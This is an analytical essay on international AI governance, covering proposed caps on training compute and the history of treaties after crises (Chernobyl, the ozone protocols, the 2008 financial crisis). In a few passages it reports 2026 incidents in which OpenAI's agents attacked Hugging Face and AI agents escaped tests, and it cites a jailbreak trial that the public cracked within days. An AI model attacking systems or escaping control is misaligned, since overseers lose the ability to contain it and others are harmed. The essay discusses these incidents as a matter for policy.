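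Scher and colleagues try to solve this by regulating training runs and chips. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is one arithmetic calculation by a chip. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement and can add other countries.

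The treaty's main limit is low enough to forbid a company from training DeepSeek-R1 again. That Chinese model, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Existing models could stay in use, but the halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control.

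The plan is strongest in how it would respond to a breach. Members would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the offending project. This is a stronger threat than any in the five older treaties, but a mistaken accusation could lead to an attack on a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They therefore propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building measures, so their approach is closer to that of advocates of small steps than their final goal suggests.

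### What a cap permits after two years

Suppose the United States and China agree today to ban any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. An H100 chip running at about half its top speed performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run at the cap would keep about 23,000 chips busy for 100 days, which is hard to hide.

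Better software would loosen this cap. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap after *t* years produces a model that would have needed:

10²⁶ × *g*ᵗ operations today

Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. The sixfold rate is a guess at what might happen if AI systems did more of the research themselves. The table shows the result of each rate after two years.

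| | Today | After two years at 3× | After two years at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| What a run at the cap is worth in today's operations | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Cap needed to keep the original limit on ability | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s needed to reach that ability in 100 days | 23,000 | 2,600 | 640 |

If the governments don't change the number, the cap becomes 9 to 36 times looser without anyone cheating. If they lower it to keep up, they have to find much smaller projects. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and 640 chips fall below that. Progress could be slower than in the table, since researchers need large experiments to find some of these improvements and the cap would limit those experiments. It could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's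 language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2.

This arithmetic is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 unmonitored H100s would need four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five months. At six times a year, they could do it in 40 days. Scher and colleagues would stop these gains by banning research that advances general AI, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a method for running an existing model with less computation may also help to train a better one, so enforcing the ban would require judging the purpose of research, the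 same problem that weakened the Biological Weapons Convention.

Scher and Thiergart say that checking for large training runs "appears difficult" overall, but they describe one option that resembles the rule on tanker equipment. Inspectors could limit how much data passes between groups of 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for the groups to train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. A single group of 128 H100s would take about 50 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. With a 36-fold gain, it could match that run in about 17 months, so this limit would need revising too.

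A cap of this kind could gain a few years if monitoring equipment were ready on the first day, but it would be a poor way to stop AI progress permanently. Baker and colleagues add that even if companies comply with the cap, someone still has to show that it reduces the danger.

### The autonomous weapons talks

For more than a decade, governments have discussed banning or limiting autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the laser ban, met in Geneva. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's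 128 member states decide everything by consensus. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts who will draft the accord may still recommend that it be binding, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". Campaigners called it a delay. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

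Autonomous weapons are hard to ban partly because governments disagree about how much human control a weapon needs, though almost everyone favours some. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its later definition of the unacceptable kind covers only weapons nobody could stop after launch. The Red Cross proposes a more usable division. It would ban unpredictable systems and those that attack people directly, and restrict the rest. An army could then use an autonomous system against incoming missiles but not against infantry. Even so, a drone that selects its own human target can look the same as one with a pilot, so investigators would struggle to prove a breach.

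Some observers want the willing countries to leave the consensus process, as Canada did over landmines. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. The willing countries could probably finish a treaty by 2028. Going by the landmine case, it would restrain its members, discourage some exports and embarrass a few outsiders, but it would do much less to change how the United States, Russia or China prepares for war.

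### What governments said in autumn 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing supports a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He wrote that this would need cooperation with China, and that the United States should keep its limits on selling China advanced chips. Trump called attempts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xi has asked for a global framework for governing AI, but this falls well short of an offer to limit training.

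In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it", VOA reported. Bessent, his Treasury secretary, warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, as its government has described it so far, would not cap what companies may build.

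The employees who signed the July letter asked for less than many headlines implied. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They asked for tools, which Fortune (2026) described as ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. A government that opposes any limit could still fund these tools, which would address what is currently a cap's greatest weakness.

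### Whether a failed attempt does harm

Supporters of a cap answer these doubts by arguing that if governments refuse to propose a limit because it will probably fail, they guarantee that there will be none. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for 24 years before Gorbachev accepted them, which nobody could have predicted in 1963. Public opinion on AI could also change faster than it did on missiles.

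Sceptics reply that a failed ban can discredit later ones. The record is mixed. After the Soviet Union broke the informal halt to nuclear testing in 1961, the United States refused to consider another informal halt for underground tests. But the failure of an early ban on gas weapons did not prevent later ones. At The Hague in 1899, most of the European powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and its defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Gas injured about a million soldiers during the war. Partly because of this, governments banned its use again in 1925, and they banned its possession in 1993.

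A failed proposal usually does little harm. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach a deal at Reykjavik but still went on to sign the INF Treaty. A signed ban can do much more harm if one side secretly breaks it after the other has stopped. Moscow never used the advantage it gained from its secret germ weapons programme. But a secret lead in AI would be useful every day, in business and espionage as well as war, so the honest side would start to lose as soon as the other cheated.

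Governments can therefore propose a cap long before it would be safe to rely on one. A draft could set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, to take effect only after meters have run in both countries' large data centres for six months and each side's engineers are satisfied that they work. If the meters failed, the two governments would have lost some time and money, but neither would have stopped training because of a promise it could not check.

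## Using a crisis or near miss to reach agreement

A government can draft a cap or a reporting duty and then wait years for its rival to want one. A crisis sometimes ends the wait, as the Cuban missile crisis did for a partial test ban that negotiators had already drafted. But other disasters killed thousands of people and led to no treaty for years, so a government that hopes to use an AI accident to reach agreement needs to know why some crises lead to treaties sooner than others.

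### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known model of these moments in 1984, after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that governments suddenly take up ideas experts have proposed for years when three separate "streams" come together. Officials must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must be favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. A "policy window" then opens, usually for a short time. The people who use it best, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have often promoted one solution for years and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

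Kingdon studied a single government, but a treaty needs the streams to meet in several governments at once. Rivals may also draw opposite lessons from the same event. The model is easy to apply with hindsight, because if nothing changed, one can always say the politics were wrong.

It helps to ask four questions that an observer could answer the day after an accident. Did it harm people in other countries? Is the cause clear? Is there a body that could draft an agreement? Does that body already have a text? Harm abroad and a clear cause make a problem hard for other governments to ignore, while a drafting body and a text give them a ready solution. Politics has to be judged separately.

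### Two conventions after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments agreed on two treaties in five months. One requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents. The other requires them to tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could lend, and to answer a request for help promptly, though they may refuse it. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) and Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* give most of the dates.

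| Date | Step | Days after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 1986 | Swedish instruments detect the fallout | 2 |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board calls a meeting of government experts | 25 |
| 21 July | Experts from 62 states begin drafting | 86 |
| 15 August | They adopt both texts by consensus | 111 |
| 26 September | A special IAEA conference adopts the treaties | 153 |
| 27 October | The notification treaty enters into force | 184 |
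| 26 February 1987 | The assistance treaty enters into force | 306 |

The experts could finish in 25 days because others had already done much of the work. The IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency help in 1967. After the American accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the agency to convene a group to prepare a treaty. Governments expected that to take too long, so the agency wrote voluntary guidelines instead, in 1984 on mutual help and in 1985 on which accidents to report. A later IAEA collection of papers contains working drafts of both 1986 agreements alongside those guidelines.

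Political conditions were unusually favourable to an agreement. The Soviet Union had hidden the accident and needed to win back trust. In a televised speech on 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an international system for giving prompt warning of nuclear accidents, and the IAEA's board acted a week later. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the agency, so states did not have to negotiate over who would host the talks.

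The drafters also made it easy for the treaties to take effect. The notification treaty entered into force once three states had consented, and any other state could apply it provisionally from the day it signed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), most countries with working nuclear power plants promised to observe it at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, needed 65 ratifications and took more than four years to enter into force.

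Negotiating so quickly weakened the treaty. Experts disagreed about which accidents to cover, and the chairman had to send the IAEA's board a list of competing proposals. The final treaty has the loose reporting threshold that let Russia stay silent about suspected accidents in 2017 and 2019. It also did nothing to make reactors safer. A treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, followed only in 1994. It covers only civil power plants on land and relies on governments reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties.

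### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its regulator, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Abroad, the main results were voluntary, such as the safety reviews that the IAEA has carried out at countries' invitation since 1982.

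Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and the United States could fix the failures by itself. It did lead to the guidelines that drafters used for the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents. The American nuclear industry also set up a safety institute after the accident, and the world's nuclear operators copied it when they formed an international association in 1989.

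Fukushima was a much worse accident, in the same top category as Chernobyl. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm was in Japan, and treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries already existed. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed owners to upgrade old reactors so that an accident could not contaminate land for years. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. By then the cause of the accident was clear and governments had a specific proposal to consider, but unlike the 1986 treaties, the amendment would have cost the owners of old plants a lot of money.

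### A banking crisis, a computer worm and a pandemic

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) discuss three other cases in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They count the response to the 2008 financial crisis as the most successful. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, regulators understood how the losses spread, and central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III, which raised the best-quality capital a bank must normally hold from 2% of its risk-weighted assets to 7%. Neither was a treaty, and both built on earlier work. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

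WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Many organisations had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Britain then reorganised how it handles cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the attack helped to clarify what states may not do in cyberspace. That overstates its effect, because UN experts had already agreed on the main norms in 2015, and a month after WannaCry they failed to agree on their next report. The attackers had used a hacking tool leaked from the American National Security Agency, and no major power wanted to give up such tools.

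COVID-19 did enormous harm in every country, but the United States and China blamed each other for it, and scientists still dispute its origin. In 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It has no means of enforcement, and the United States had withdrawn from the talks.

| Shock | Harm across borders? | Clear cause? | Body able to draft? | Text at hand? | International result |
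|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Only model agreements | Voluntary reviews, then guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, older rules to revise | New board and stricter standards |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes, an existing treaty | Voluntary plan |
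| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Almost none |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Weak treaty after five years |

Only Chernobyl has a plain "yes" in all four columns. Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and I would not assume that meeting all four guarantees an agreement, because a government that had wanted to block the 1986 treaties could probably have done so.

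The agreements that followed shocks were mostly narrow and aimed at the failure that had just happened. The Soviet Union's silence after Chernobyl led to a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents, and banks with too little capital led to higher capital requirements. Slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a civilian reactor, led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A disaster shows everybody the same failure, so governments with different interests can agree to fix that failure and little else. If an AI agent escaped from a test, the likely result would therefore be a rule about reporting escapes. A government that wanted a cap on the size of training runs would have to persuade others that the size of the run had caused the escape.

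### Crises that led nowhere

Researchers usually find these cases by starting with a well-known agreement or disaster, which makes crises seem more likely to produce agreements than they are. Suppose 15 of the world's 20 main safety treaties followed a disaster, but there were 300 comparable disasters over the same period. Only 5% of those disasters would have led to one of the treaties.

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people within days. An international convention on major industrial accidents came nine years later, and only about 20 countries have ratified it.

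Near misses are even easier to overlook. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger, so both leaders knew of the problem. Their countries already had a hotline and an agreement on nuclear accidents to build on, but no new agreement followed. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan the next month, and relations collapsed.

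The bias also makes it easy to overlook agreements that needed no disaster. Governments banned weapons in Antarctica and nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had used them there, and blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle.

### The case for preparing a text now

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding rules on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspectors who need to see model weights. A crisis might change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. They think agreement would be most likely after an accident that hurts all the major powers about equally, in a field such as finance that already has institutions and experts with authority.

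One proposal is for governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, because it is hard to draft well in an emergency. Each text would set out the treaty's scope, main duties and compliance rules, and would be divided into modules so that governments could use the parts that fit the crisis. It would rely on existing means of enforcement where possible. Governments would also agree beforehand on "red lines", such as AI help with designing a biological weapon, and on the steps they would take if someone crossed one. Other proposals include giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, building shutdown mechanisms into AI systems, and rehearsing crises.

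The precedent cited is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators. American officials had a draft ready years before enough governments supported it. The example supports drafting early, but no crisis led governments to support this agreement.

A draft should be easier to agree on than a treaty because it commits nobody. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave difficult questions, including enforcement and who bears the costs, until governments approve the treaty. But the United States and China disagree on these questions, so they could reach a crisis with the most important parts of the text still blank. A draft that one of them wrote alone might look to the other like an attempt to lock in an advantage, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

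The most serious objection is that the crisis may come too late, or be too large to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and do not recommend waiting for a disaster, but a politician could still use the argument as an excuse to wait. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and that governments should prepare before then. A crisis can also make rivals more hostile, as COVID-19 did, and a government that blames its rival for an AI disaster may speed up its own AI development.

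Haste can also produce bad rules. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, reformers demanded enough for everyone on board. In July 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, an American passenger ship that was already unstable, added boats and rafts because of a new law. Three weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight. A rushed AI rule could cause harm too, for instance by requiring every developer to send details of an AI's escape to a shared database that hackers could steal.

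### What followed the 2026 AI incidents

Chatham House published the paper in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the months after the attack are a small test of its account. Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters reported most of the responses in the table.

| 2026 | Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI, by choice |
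| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Nobody so far |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until it has better safeguards | OpenAI, by choice |
| 25 September | Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Neither government, until they write the terms |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | The companies, voluntarily |
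| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, confirms an investigation of AI companies | Nobody so far |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI in Shenzhen | Nobody, since there is no agreed text |

Not all of this happened because of the incidents. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Washington and Beijing had already held talks on AI in 2024. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying the new dialogue would protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. Governments could have announced those aims without any accident. China described the dialogue differently, as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important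 pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The cause of the Hugging Face attack was fairly clear once OpenAI had identified its own agents as responsible. The other conditions were only weakly met. Nobody died, and neither that attack nor the Medicare intrusion is known to have done much harm across borders, so Beijing could treat the incidents as an American company's problem. The banking crisis, by contrast, hit every large economy.

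The two countries also had no body that could draft an agreement for both of them, since the US–China dialogue did not exist until September. Researchers had published reporting criteria and even a draft treaty, but the two governments had not worked on any text together. The politics favoured talks but not limits. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters, but Trump remained opposed to international ones.

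The response therefore looked more like the one after Three Mile Island than the one after Chernobyl. Companies accepted outside auditors, much as American nuclear operators accepted inspections by their own institute in 1979, and the international results were voluntary. The White House accord is weaker, however, because the nuclear institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and no American regulator has comparable power over frontier AI.

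Three Mile Island became useful internationally because officials spent the next few years writing guidelines. The US–China dialogue could likewise write a short text on reporting escaped agents, and its engineers could test the draft on the two 2026 incidents. If the text were a political commitment that took effect once both governments signed, it would not have to wait for the Senate. Diplomats had seven years between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but AI is developing so quickly that the dialogue should probably aim to have a draft within a year.

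## Writing an agreement that can be strengthened later

If the US–China dialogue produces a short text on escaped AI agents, its wording will affect how easily the two governments can add to it. States normally change a treaty by negotiating an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it, and this can take longer than writing the treaty did. Drafters have found several ways to speed this up, and the agreements to protect the ozone layer use most of them.

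### How the ozone limits grew

Ozone in the upper atmosphere screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy this ozone. Governments spent years arguing over limits. The United States had banned most CFC sprays and wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity that would let its own factories increase output.

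In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework convention. This kind of treaty sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later treaties, called protocols. The Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research but set no limit on CFCs. Governments also agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol in 1987. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

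In September 1987 governments adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. The table gives the protocol's limits for richer countries.

| Year and place | Limit on the main CFCs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | None | Research and exchange of data |
| 1987, Montreal | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, then cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers; trade limits on outsiders |
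| 1990, London | End by 2000 | More chemicals covered; a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End by 1996 | Halons to end by 1994; limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
| 1995, Vienna | Already ending | Lower ceiling on HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | Ended | Cuts in HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate |

Less than three years after governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, they agreed to stop using them altogether. The Montreal Protocol helped by limiting each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, which officials could work out from factory and customs records. It also made the 50% cut automatic unless a two-thirds majority of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Countries that used just over a third of the chemicals could therefore insist on the cut.

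The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits on chemicals already on the list without amending the treaty. They had to seek consensus first but could decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the decision bound every party. They have always made these adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, but nobody can show that it did. The tighter limits agreed in London in June 1990 took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, and the one agreed at the same meeting did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it.

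Scientific reviews, due at least every four years, gave the parties to the Montreal Protocol regular occasions to act. In 1995, after one such review, they lowered a figure in the formula for the HCFC ceiling from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

Poorer countries had ten more years to meet the limits, and from 1991 the fund paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out, joined after governments agreed to create the fund. Members also had to stop buying the chemicals from outsiders, and later to stop selling to them, unless the outsider met the limits anyway. A country that refused to join therefore risked losing its suppliers and customers.

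CFC production had officially ended almost everywhere by 2010. Air monitoring later revealed illegal production, much of it in eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The United Nations (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of the century.

### Why the climate convention did not lead to similar cuts

Governments copied this approach for climate change. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent dangerous warming and left firm limits for later. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels, but the United States never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no target. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and is supposed to set a stronger one every five years. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher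 than in 1990.

The ozone and climate treaties differed in their texts, but the costs of cutting emissions differed far more. The climate parties never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions, so a few governments can block a decision, and neither climate protocol restricts trade with outsiders. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone.

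Trade limits and majority voting would probably not have produced similar cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, because large emitters would have refused to join a treaty that contained them. Good drafting lets willing governments act quickly, but it does little to persuade the others. AI is valuable to the economy, as fossil fuels are, but its essential equipment comes from a few companies, as CFCs did.

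The Vienna Convention on ozone is still the best example of a modest treaty that grew, though binding limits followed only two and a half years later. Governments had been negotiating those limits before they signed the convention and had set a target date for finishing. This supports signing a weak text when talks on a stronger one are already under way, but it is little evidence on whether a hotline will lead to a cap.

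### Adapting the devices to two rivals

Some of these devices would not work between the United States and China, because with two parties a majority vote requires unanimity. An automatic step could still work, because neither side could stop it alone. The two governments could agree, for example, that the threshold for reporting AI incidents drops after a year to include near misses unless both vote to keep the old threshold. A government that disliked the step would have to withdraw openly, whereas under ordinary rules it could refuse to discuss the change.

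The ozone protocol also gives each chemical a weight for how much ozone it destroys, and the parties can revise the weights through the quick procedure. A cap on AI training could weight computing operations similarly. If researchers found that a new method got twice as much ability from each operation, officials could count its operations double and leave the cap unchanged. But companies keep their best methods secret, so officials might learn of the improvement late.

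Changing a technical list is easier than changing a duty, but it still takes time. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family to the treaty's list of chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020 and was the first to the list since the treaty came into force in 1997.

Funding and trade measures would matter more in a wider agreement. Countries that host foreign data centres may need money to hire inspectors, and exporters could withhold advanced chips from those that refuse to join.

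### Framework conventions for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that a global framework convention may be the most workable way to govern AI. They think states disagree about too much to write one detailed treaty, and that separate treaties could leave an American-led group and a Chinese-led group with different rules. Both groups could join a framework that starts with vague promises on safety and on sharing AI's benefits, then add detail as the technology becomes clearer.

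One weakness of framework agreements is that a government can treat a vague duty as the most it has to do. Stronger agreements can also be slow to follow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came into force 11 and 22 years after the climate convention did. States usually choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and they face the same deadlock when they negotiate the protocols.

Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid convention, with detailed duties and immediate checks where states already agree and general promises elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, though deadlines can't make governments agree. It could make access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards. Their precedent is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules on shipping waste and left liability for damage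 to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not entered into force a quarter of a century later.

The hybrid also depends on how much states agree about AI. As evidence of agreement, the paper cites United Nations resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and it suggests that a convention could ban some highly advanced systems from the start. But a government can vote for such a resolution without giving anything up, so its vote is weak evidence of whether it would accept a ban.

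The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention, for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It will take effect three months after five parties ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

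By late October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not one. The EU said it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed. The convention has therefore changed very little so far.

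The text of the Council of Europe's AI convention is weak. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin research institute, expects exemptions for the private sector and national security to reduce its effect. States can either apply the convention's rules to companies or take "other appropriate measures", an option that the United States pressed for, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*. These concessions made the convention easier to sign, but most signatories still haven't ratified it, and China took no part.

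The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026, in Hungarian). Governments gain a reputation for supporting AI rules by signing, while ratifying would start regular meetings where other members could interpret the rules and monitor how each government applied them. Slow parliaments are another possible explanation, and two years is not an unusual wait for a treaty. But the first ozone protocol was complete two and a half years after its framework, and the AI convention is not yet operating.

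### Loosening or ending a limit

Governments may also need a way to relax a limit. A cap on AI training would mean giving up medical and economic gains, so the countries that join will want to know when it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit clauses of existing treaties and found that none of the treaties sets conditions for lifting its limits once the danger has passed. The clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

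| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until someone ended it | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
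| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after three years | United States, twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's text requires three.)

Finke assumes a cap on computing power that China and the NATO countries have signed, and looks for a good condition for raising it. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection to the danger, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A condition based on safety research would track the danger better, but governments might never agree that researchers had met it. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system without finding a single trick that drew harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers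 opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. A condition based on the number of accidents would reward anyone who staged or hid one.

The recommended agreement would fix the cap for five years and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. This right to leave would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

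Because extending a cap requires agreement, a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. The lapse of the last US–Russian nuclear cap in February 2026 shows how easily a limit can end this way. Governments could instead keep the cap in place until they agree to raise it, but they would hesitate to sign an agreement that might never end. A compromise would be to extend the cap automatically once, for two years, and then require a new decision.

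The short notice period protects members against outsiders, but a member could also use the four months to prepare its data centres and start a forbidden training run the day after leaving. The Washington Naval Treaty's two-year notice gave rivals much longer to respond.

### Signs that a small accord is growing

A government can spend years promising to strengthen an accord without doing so. Outsiders can watch for signs that the promise is real, and it is best to choose those signs before the accord starts, when nobody has results to defend.

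| Sign | Growing | Serving as an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the channel | Governments report near misses before journalists find them | Officials exchange only test messages |
| Scope | Each review adds events or organisations, such as armed forces | The list stays the same |
| Shared data | Both sides keep a joint record of incidents, then compare test results | Each side publishes its own summary |
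| Law at home | Companies must report to their government | Leaders cite the accord when they reject new laws |
| Timetable | Drafts appear on the promised dates | Officials agree to meet again |

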